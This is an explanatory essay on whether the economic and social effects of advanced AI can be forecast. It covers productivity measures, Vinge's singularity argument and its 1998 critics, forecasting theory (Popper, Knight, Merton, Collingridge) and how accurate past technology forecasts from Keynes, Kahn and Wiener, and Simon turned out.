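# Can the Social and Economic Consequences of Advanced AI Be Predicted?

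## What is being forecast, and what would count as success?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. These systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and economists, AI companies and governments are trying to predict how further progress will affect growth, jobs, wealth and social life. Their forecasts vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one projection in which AI makes the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, and another in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse. The two need not conflict, because the first is an estimate of what AI will do, while the second describes an economy in which machines already outperform most workers. Much of the disagreement over AI's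 effects similarly comes from comparing forecasts of different things, so it helps to establish first what each forecaster is predicting.

### Advanced AI and transformative AI

*Advanced AI* is the broad term for the strongest systems now in use and anything stronger that may follow. In December 2026 the best systems work as agents, planning and carrying out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the evaluation group METR estimated that one leading model could complete half of the jobs that take a person nearly five hours (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). The systems' skills remain uneven, and they are still far behind people in physical work.

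*Transformative AI* is a narrower term. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave it its usual meaning in 2016, AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers add speed. For example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but much faster and wider. These definitions depend on the technology's outcome, so a system could pass every exam and still not qualify if few people used it.

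Other writers define advanced AI by what it can do rather than by its effect on the economy. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They take it to mean millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. A forecast that such systems would transform the economy could turn out to be wrong, whereas "transformative AI" transforms the economy by definition, which leaves only whether and when it will come to be forecast.

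Economists want a measurable outcome, and most use *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery that doubles its bakers and ovens and sells twice the bread has no TFP growth, but if better planning lets it make 10 percent more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP grows by 10 percent. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a cruder measure because it rises when the bakery just buys more ovens. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

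American TFP grew by around 2 percent a year after the Second World War, according to the summary of the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Meeting that bar would take three to five times as much growth, or 6 to 10 percent a year. Productivity doubles in 35 years at 2 percent, in 12 years at 6 percent, and in a little over seven years at 10 percent. Syverson (2026) discusses a recent rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. Economists care a great deal about a rise like that if it lasts, but it is less than a one-and-a-half-fold increase, and it began while investment in AI was still small.

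The definition has three weaknesses. It needs a stated baseline, since a historical average of 1 percent would put the threshold at 3 to 5 percent. An economy could also grow very fast by adding robots and data centres, with little TFP growth, and so fall short of the definition despite changing radically. And official statistics may miss the change. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital goods and of better-quality services. Some writers therefore look at total output and use the term *explosive growth*, which Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts at about ten times the rates now common in the richest economies. A common threshold is 30 percent a year, at which an economy doubles in under three years.

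Growth says nothing about who gains from it. Three further measures come up again and again in the forecasts:

- The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. If a café earns $100 after paying its suppliers, and $60 of that goes to the staff, its labour share is 60 percent. A machine that replaces a barista may raise the café's income and lower the share.
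- The *labour force participation rate* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. A dismissed cashier who sends out applications still counts, and one who gives up or retires does not. The American rate was 62.6 percent in 2025. An ageing population pulls it down with no help from AI.
- The *elasticity of substitution* is a number for how easily one input replaces another. Butter and margarine have a high one. Taxis and taxi drivers have had a very low one, since a firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh car. When the number is below one, the scarce input limits output however cheap the other becomes.

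### Capability, deployment, societal effect

Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, separate three stages that people often conflate when they talk about AI's "arrival". A *capability* exists once a single system can perform the task, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. A *societal effect* begins when the technology measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security on a significant scale. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and households, happens between the first stage and the last.

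Machine translation has gone through all three. The capability existed in rough form by 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. The OECD's *Not lost in translation*, a study of job adverts for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019, still warned of poor accuracy. People used the app anyway, in some places much more than in others. The economic historians Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes used these differences in *Lost in translation* (2025), which compares 695 local labour markets in the United States. They found that translator employment fell where more people had taken up Google Translate, and that demand for foreign-language skills weakened in other jobs too. They backed the comparison with a statistical technique for telling cause from coincidence, but measured adoption by regional interest in the app, which is a stand-in for use.

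Over much the same years, American translation revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, Frey and Llanos-Paredes write in an account of their study for Convoco. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that Google Translate had slowed the profession's growth, but that the number of translators dropped markedly only in the last five years. Their share of all US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak.

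Forecasters in 2010 could have agreed completely about how translation software would develop and still disagreed about its effects. A forecast that phones would soon give a usable translation of a menu would have been right. A forecast that translation companies would therefore shrink would have been wrong for at least a decade. A forecast that translators would lose work would have been right about the direction, but anyone who expected the big fall in work within five years would have been early, and anyone who expected the occupation to vanish would have been wrong.

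The delay between stages varies. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into industry-wide productivity gains, whereas the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, though user numbers measure deployment rather than productivity. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast effects. A researcher who expects *artificial general intelligence* (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Similarly, *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, measures capability rather than use, so a translator's exposure may be close to total even in a town where no client uses the software.

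### Kinds of forecast

Because effects come after capability and diffusion, anyone who forecasts effects is also forecasting the other two, at least implicitly. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate these forecasts. They asked economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public for *unconditional forecasts* of growth, total factor productivity, participation and inequality, meaning what each person expected all things considered. Then they asked for *conditional forecasts* of the same quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of each pace. They reminded respondents that the three scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would adopt it.

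An unconditional forecast can look unremarkable even when it includes a dramatic conditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, as the average economist in the survey did, and expects growth of 5 percent a year if it comes and 2 percent if it does not (the growth figures are invented). The overall expectation is 0.14 × 5 + 0.86 × 2, or about 2.4 percent, which looks like business as usual. A second forecaster who is certain of rapid progress but expects it to have little effect on growth could also forecast 2.4 percent, despite disagreeing with the first about both the likelihood of rapid progress and its effect.

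At a conference in September 2025, Agrawal and colleagues asked economists to assume that the country of geniuses exists and work out what follows in their own fields. A conditional argument like this can be sound even if the assumption never comes true, so it gives no support to the assumption.

A *scenario* is a possible future worked out in detail, with or without a probability. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. The precision of that figure doesn't make it likely. Sarma and colleagues defend scenarios as planning tools, much as defence ministries prepare for a plausible and grave attack without first agreeing on its odds. On that view, a scenario is good if it leads people to prepare well, even if it never happens.

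Forecasts also differ in how much they specify. "AI will reduce the number of translators" gives only a direction. Adding "by a fifth" gives a size, and adding "before 2026" gives a timing. "Those who remain will mostly correct machine drafts for lower pay" describes social form, meaning how people will arrange their work and lives around the technology. Direction is the easiest to get right, since there are often only two options. Forecasts of social form are the hardest to check, because someone must first decide what to count.

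### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of an event that either happens or does not, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and an answer of "50 percent" always scores 0.25.

One example is a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that mathematicians singled out in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the seven by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. If AI solves one by then, *o* is 1, and a forecast of 81 percent scores 0.19², or about 0.04, while a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.7², or 0.49. If it doesn't, *o* is 0, and the same forecasts score about 0.66 and 0.09.

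Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but announces *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a person who believes the chance is 70 percent but announces 100 percent can expect a worse score, 0.30 instead of 0.21.

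A forecaster can get the better score on a single question by luck. Over many questions, one can check *calibration*, which means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Similarly, if an economist gives ranges with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them should contain the true figure. A fair scoring rule should also penalize wide ranges, because a forecast of between minus 50 and plus 50 percent growth would almost always be right.

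A scenario without a probability can't be scored, because there is no *p* to put into the formula. If GDP in 2030 turns out barely higher, that won't make Anthropic's extreme scenario wrong, because Anthropic described that future without predicting it. With a 10 percent probability attached, the scenario would score 0.01 if it didn't happen and 0.81 if it did. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so at most one set of the answers people gave for slow, moderate and rapid progress can ever be scored.

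Forecasters must also decide what counts as a yes. Platforms such as Metaculus, where thousands of volunteers enter probabilities, cannot settle a question as loose as "has general AI arrived?", so they substitute a list of tests. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates too early for the broader idea, since a narrow target is easier to reach. They add that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose judgement of advanced AI deserves trust. Karger and colleagues asked for figures that others can check, but the figures for 2050 cannot be checked until then.

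### Bodies, costs and who is in charge

Much of the gap between what AI can do and its effects depends on three things. One is *embodiment*, whether an AI system has a machine, such as a robot or a vehicle, that lets it act in the physical world. Software can design a kitchen, but a person or a robot has to install it. In the survey's rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory. A forecaster who doubts this but accepts the rest of the scenario should expect a different economy.

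Another is *economic viability*, which means that using AI for a task costs less, with all costs included, than the next best way of doing it. Karger and colleagues built part of this into their scenarios by counting a capability as achieved only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability, which a laboratory demonstration does not guarantee.

The last is who is in charge. A *human-directed system* may work unsupervised for weeks, but identifiable people control its goals and earnings and decide whether it keeps running. An *independently operating system* would in practice set its own goals and control resources, with no person deciding for it. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who contributed to the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, already analyse markets in which AI agents are economic actors. Even basic measures depend on who is in charge. The labour share divides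 income between workers and owners, and a machine that kept its earnings would be neither.

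## Are the consequences of greater-than-human intelligence unforeseeable in principle?

Anyone who forecasts the effects of advanced AI assumes that people can reason about a world in which machines may be more intelligent than they are. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, denied this in the best-known argument that such forecasts must fail. Philosophers and economists had already raised three doubts that apply to most forecasts about society: nobody can know in advance what people will discover, some uncertainties have no known probabilities, and people change their behavior when they hear a forecast.

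An argument that these consequences are unforeseeable may show only that nobody can forecast details, such as which company will succeed with which product, or it may show that no forecast deserves any trust. These conclusions are easy to confuse, so it is important to check which forecasts each argument rules out.

### Vinge's prediction horizon

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon produce greater-than-human intelligence, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As Vinge later explained, he borrowed the word from mathematics and physics to mean a place where a simple model stops working. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. His argument has four steps:

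1. People will build minds cleverer than any human being.
2. Those minds will then drive progress, including the design of still cleverer minds, at increasing speed.
3. People cannot model how a much cleverer mind thinks.
4. Events will come to depend on that thinking, so people cannot forecast them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot model a much cleverer mind, which Vinge supported mainly with analogies. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Vinge also cited the experience of his fellow novelists, who had once set their unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead but now found that they could extrapolate carefully only decades ahead.

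Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman one is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. This distinction limits his argument that the consequences are unforeseeable, because people can estimate roughly what a thousand good engineers would achieve in ten years. If machines did the same work in a month, their thinking would still be familiar despite the startling speed. The "country of geniuses in a data center" would be largely weakly superhuman, as long as its members were no cleverer than the brightest people.

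Vinge himself made forecasts about superhuman minds. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that after some years of thinking, the prisoner would give the captors advice that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge predicted the escape from the prisoner's aim and abilities, without being able to say what the advice would be.

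### The 1998 discussion

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list in September 1998. Earlier critics had mostly doubted that machines would ever match people. Vinge noted that this group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

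The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "singularity" for three separate claims: that change will become extremely fast, that machines will become far cleverer than people, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Any one of them could be true without the others. For example, a bank balance that doubled every week would grow very fast but would be easy to predict. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day three months ahead, although the atmosphere isn't speeding up. Sandberg later counted nine meanings of the word in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and he too lists the prediction horizon separately from accelerating change and from an intelligence explosion.

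Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim because it implies that nobody can know anything about the world after the transition to greater-than-human intelligence. If so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. This consequence is unwelcome, but it does not disprove the claim. Bostrom also gave positive reasons to expect some foresight, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

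If many independent superintelligent agents compete, economic rationality should make parts of their behaviour predictable. An agent that needs electricity for any purpose will prefer a cheap supply to an expensive one, and an agent that wastes resources will lose ground to one that doesn't. Bostrom suspected, however, that there might be only one dominant agent, in which case he would base his predictions on its values. Its builders are in a position to choose those values, and its technology would let it shape the world to match them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and work out the world that each would lead to.

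Bostrom acknowledged that the builders might give the machine values they did not intend. He also saw that, even with the values known, it could be hard to compute which arrangement of the world serves them best, and harder still to imagine living in it. The first problem looks like the most serious today, because developers shape a system's values through training and cannot reliably check the result. The argument from competition requires only scarce resources and agents that pursue their aims fairly consistently, but it helps predict little beyond prices and investment, and almost nothing about family life or politics.

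The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to treating predictability as all or nothing. A forecaster who gives unequal probabilities to different futures already knows something, and the laws of physics exclude some futures. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), similarly insists that AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent. Nielsen was much less confident about predicting society. He was not sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, because people already forecast them badly.

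Hanson thought people could say quite a lot about a world with greater-than-human intelligence. He argued against the goldfish analogy on the grounds that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have a general language in which they can describe minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand and manage things that no individual can. Hanson therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, rather than impossible to foresee past a certain point, as Vinge believed. In a message headed *Singularity*, he told the list that Vinge differed from others mostly on timing. Many people accept that the world could become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

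Hanson applies standard social science to strange futures, including, in a later book, an economy of emulated human minds. He defends this approach by arguing that the best established theories are general. Supply and demand depend on scarcity and choice, which remain when the buyer is a machine. In 1998 he used ordinary growth economics to argue that a jump in intelligence lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, which produces a single jump in output. Faster growth afterwards would need a separate argument.

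The method works best where the new minds resemble human ones. An emulated mind would keep human motives, so findings about human workers might carry over to it. A machine with other motives would still face prices, but economists could not assume that it saves, rests or values company as people do. Much of what economists know about labour markets comes from measuring such behaviour, not from general theory.

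In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had come to find it more plausible that a superhuman mind might have a fairly human-like part making the decisions, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He claimed that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and kept the stronger claim, that such minds are unknowable, as an intuition. The milder claim is compatible with forecasting if forecasters widen their ranges.

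### Predicting the win without the moves

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a short proof of part of Vinge's claim. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, then supposes that some person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

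The proof covers exact and consistent prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. For example, even a beginner can often guess that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, explained in 2008 why so much remains predictable. In the 1998 discussion he had gone further than Vinge, arguing that not even game theory would still apply after the Singularity. His 2008 view was different, and he illustrated it with a game between Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, and a weaker player. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor riding to the airport with a friend through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but knows where the car will end up.

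A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a spectator who knows only the rules of chess and guesses at random has about a 1 in 10⁶² chance of naming 40 of Kasparov's moves in a row. Yet the same spectator might reasonably be 99 percent sure of the result. That confidence comes from knowing what Kasparov wants and how good he is at getting it.

This refutes the idea that people can know nothing about minds cleverer than their own, but it is less useful for forecasting society, for three reasons. First, an AI system's goal may be vague or hidden, unlike the goal of chess. Second, Kasparov's opponent was weaker. When two players are equally strong, one can't predict the winner from knowing that both want to win. Third, the prediction covers only what the player is aiming at. Someone who correctly predicts that Kasparov will win still can't say which pieces will be on the board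 at the end. Similarly, if a company tells a very capable system to cut its delivery costs, one can be fairly sure that costs will fall, but the number of drivers who lose their jobs is a side effect that depends on how the system cuts them. Yampolskiy says that any desirable state of the world can be reached by endless paths, most of them with bad side effects. Effects on work, inequality and social life are often side effects of this kind.

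The limits on a system's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. Arbital notes, for example, that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Such limits are clearest where people know the rules well, as in chemistry, and least clear in fields such as human psychology, where people still discover new ways to influence one another.

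Large totals can also be more predictable than their parts. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to learn the exact future pattern is to run every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler models that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems. Economists hope for something similar when they forecast total employment without knowing who will hire whom. Nobody has shown that such totals would be predictable in an economy full of superhuman agents.

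### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper held that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, could predict its own future results, so his argument would also apply to a superhuman forecaster.

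Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel's invention has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it. AI's effects also depend on discoveries that have not yet been made. A forecaster in 2026 cannot describe a drug that an AI system will discover in 2035, and so cannot predict that drug's particular effects on hospitals or pensions.

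But one can predict that a discovery will come without knowing its content. The experts who put odds on AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 could not have written down a solution. In 2026 OpenAI's systems proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this result, on one of the seven Millennium problems, among AI's recent feats. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. For much of that time engineers could plan around the trend without knowing how anyone would build the future chips. Popper would have replied that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, which is a good reason to doubt a long extrapolation but not to ignore the trend.

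Popper also limited his own conclusion by accepting social predictions of the form "under these conditions, that will happen", which he regarded as the proper way to test economic theories. He contrasted a forecast that a typhoon is coming with an engineer's statement that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand one. The engineer's statement is useful whether or not the typhoon arrives. Forecasts of growth under slow or rapid AI progress are conditional in the same way, so Popper's argument mostly affects unconditional forecasts.

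Unknown future discoveries become a bigger problem for forecasts as research speeds up. If AI systems did fifty years' worth of research in ten, a ten-year forecast would have to cover as many unknown discoveries as a fifty-year forecast does now.

### Uncertainty without odds

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk has measurable odds. A champagne maker knows from experience roughly what share of bottles will burst, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty, in Knight's sense, applies to situations too unusual for their odds to be measured. John Maynard Keynes gave examples in 1937, including the prospect of a European war and how long a new invention would take to become obsolete. He thought there was no scientific basis for assigning any probability to such matters.

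The arrival of superhuman machines looks like an extreme case, since there are no earlier instances to count. The average economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. That number was a judgement, so it was less well grounded than the champagne maker's, which came from counting past cases.

Decision theorists such as Leonard Savage held that judgements can still be probabilities. Someone who would pay at most 14 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if rapid progress comes is treating the chance as 14 percent. People can use such numbers to compare plans, and can check them afterwards with the Brier score without ever knowing the "true" odds. But they can't be assured in advance that the numbers are any good. A forecaster may be well calibrated on elections and oil prices but have no skill at predicting an event that nobody has seen before.

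Rapid growth makes this worse. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for more efficient methods, then round down. Suppose a forecaster is unsure only whether the yearly factor is 8 or 12. The high estimate is 1.5 times the low one after one year, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the low one after ten. Effective compute rises greatly under both estimates, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the mean or median forecast may then be of little use for decisions. A range, or a plan that works tolerably across several scenarios, would be safer.

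### When people hear the forecast

A forecast about people, unlike a weather forecast, may change what it predicts. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described how this can make a forecast come true or prove false. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. In a 1936 paper, he suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to prevent that misery by encouraging them to organise.

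Forecasts about AI could be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. If experts announce that a profession will shrink, students may avoid it, and the workers who remain may be scarce and well paid. A forecast that every competitor will adopt AI within two years may be enough to make companies hurry to adopt it.

Public forecasts can often be accurate even when people react to them, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Suppose that 40 percent of the graduates in some subject would be out of work in five years if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast discourages enough students to lower the result by half a point. The outcome is then 40 − 0.5*f*, where *f* is the forecast. If an economist announces 40 percent, the result will be 20 percent, but a forecast of 26⅔ percent will be correct because the reaction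 brings the result to exactly that figure.

Such a forecast always exists if the outcome lies in a fixed range, such as 0 to 100 percent, and if a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. The forecaster still has to know how people will react, which is usually the hard part. The second condition can also fail. A contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) observes that people who know a prediction of their own actions can deliberately violate it. If someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever an expert announces, the expert cannot announce a true prediction, although a sealed one might still be right. In the case of Merton's bank, "it will fail" and "it will survive" could each come true if depositors believed it, so knowing how people react doesn't settle which will happen.

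The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about policy in 1976. Economists often use patterns in past data to predict what a new policy will do, but those patterns reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and people may behave differently under the new one. Imagine that office workers who lose their jobs to software have usually found new ones within six months. A government might use that figure to estimate the cost of a generous income guarantee, then find that the guarantee itself leads people to search for longer. Lucas thought economists could still make forecasts if they modeled how people make decisions, and so allowed for their response to the policy. Such modeling will be harder if AI systems make many of the decisions and each new version decides differently.

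### The Collingridge dilemma

Of these arguments, only Vinge's intuition that superhuman minds are unknowable would rule out every forecast of what happens after they exist, and nobody has supported it with more than analogies. The others rule out describing inventions that nobody has made yet, giving probabilities based on a track record, and extrapolating without considering how people respond. Forecasters could still predict the direction of changes, identify physical limits and make conditional claims, but much about the size, timing and social form of the changes would remain unknown.

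David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained why such ignorance is a problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot see what it will do to society. By the time its effects are visible, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Early critics of the motor car complained about dust from the roads, but few foresaw how far cities would spread. Once people lived in distant suburbs, they depended on cars, and governments could not simply remove them.

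Collingridge's dilemma arises whenever people learn something too late to act on it, even if they could in principle have foreseen it. His remedy was to rely less on prediction and to favour choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly. For example, a city might try AI tutors in a few schools and keep its teachers while it watches the results. This approach works only if effects appear gradually and people can still intervene.

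Vinge had faced the same difficulty in 1993. He thought people could still influence the Singularity by setting its initial conditions, but compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear beforehand which small push is the right one. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, he said he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer".

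## How well did past forecasts of technology's effects on society turn out?

Even if people can in principle foresee some of a technology's effects on society, they may be bad at it in practice. Inventors, economists and novelists have been predicting the effects of new machines for well over a century, and many of the dates they named have passed. Several researchers have counted how often these predictions were right.

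### Counting hits and misses

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. General technical knowledge was at best weakly linked to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was not linked to it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

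Effects are harder to forecast partly because they also depend on capability and diffusion, so errors compound. A forecaster who has a 50 percent chance of being right that a technology will arrive, and a 60 percent chance of being right about its effect if it does, will be right about both only 30 percent of the time. In a sober 1946 book on the social effects of aviation, the sociologist William Ogburn predicted that private aircraft would slightly lower the number of births. He reasoned, in a passage that Caslon Analytics reproduces, that families had put off having children to afford a car and that some would do the same to afford a plane. He may have been right about household budgets, but very few families ever bought a plane.

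The best-known set of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of eight experts independently grade each forecast on a five-point scale. According to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for Open Philanthropy, about 45 percent had average grades high enough to count as good predictions that had come true. The panel gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its lowest marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

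About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about half. Albright attributes the difference to computing and communication equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, and what they learned kept the trend going. Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate from this trend, but had nothing similar to guide their forecasts about hibernation.

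Kahn and Wiener don't seem to have known which of their forecasts were safe. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, and finds support in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five. The upper limit is then five to one, or 83 percent, so everything on the main list should have been more likely than that. If they had assigned a 90 percent probability to each of the hundred forecasts on the main list, their average Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering "50 percent".

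Most of the hundred items concern what machines would be able to do or whether people would use them, and few concern social effects. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers a wider range of subjects, including population, energy and the economy, with 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, which fits Albright's explanation. But Mullins could verify only 57 percent of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and the rest may have turned out differently.

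Measured accuracy also depends on how success is defined. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten US Army scientists to assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged their accuracy to be quite high. They counted a technology as available once anyone in an advanced country had built and tested a complete system, even if no army had used it in battle. They wanted to separate technical progress from wars and politics, so their result is mostly about technical capability. Fye and colleagues (2013), whose study they review, required the event to happen close to the forecast date, and only 14 percent of the technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead met that standard.

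### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, when Britain was sliding into the Depression and many people thought the age of rapid progress was over. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, provided there were no major wars and no major increase in population. He expected people to take much of the gain as free time. A fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work, and he thought people would find it hard to learn to live well with so little work.

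The income forecast has held up well. Growing fourfold to eightfold over a century requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Income per head in Britain and the United States has already risen between fourfold and eightfold, despite a world war and population growth in both countries.

Working hours have fallen much less. Full-time employees in both countries worked a little under 50 hours a week around 1930, and work about 40 now. If an hour's work pays six times as much as it did then, eight hours buys what 48 hours bought in 1930, and fifteen hours buys nearly twice that. Some of the free time came in forms such as longer schooling, paid holidays and retirement, but people took most of the gain as goods and services.

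Several economists tried to explain this in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga. Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also means they give up more wages for each hour they take. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo suggest that Keynes neglected the second effect because he had in mind English gentlemen who lived off their property and lost no wages by resting. Robert Frank stresses that people judge what they have by what others around them have. In his essay, Keynes had distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours own from the desire to be ahead of the neighbours. He admitted that this desire might never be satisfied, but he didn't let that change his forecast.

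Kahn and Wiener had 37 more years of evidence than Keynes, but they still sketched a leisured America in which people worked four days a week and took thirteen weeks of holiday. That schedule amounts to about 1,100 hours of work a year, compared with the roughly 1,800 hours Americans worked in 2000.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic in 1956. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 computers could keep accounts and play decent chess, but no machine could clean a hotel room or chat about the news. Four decades later, machines still can't do all the physical work that people can.

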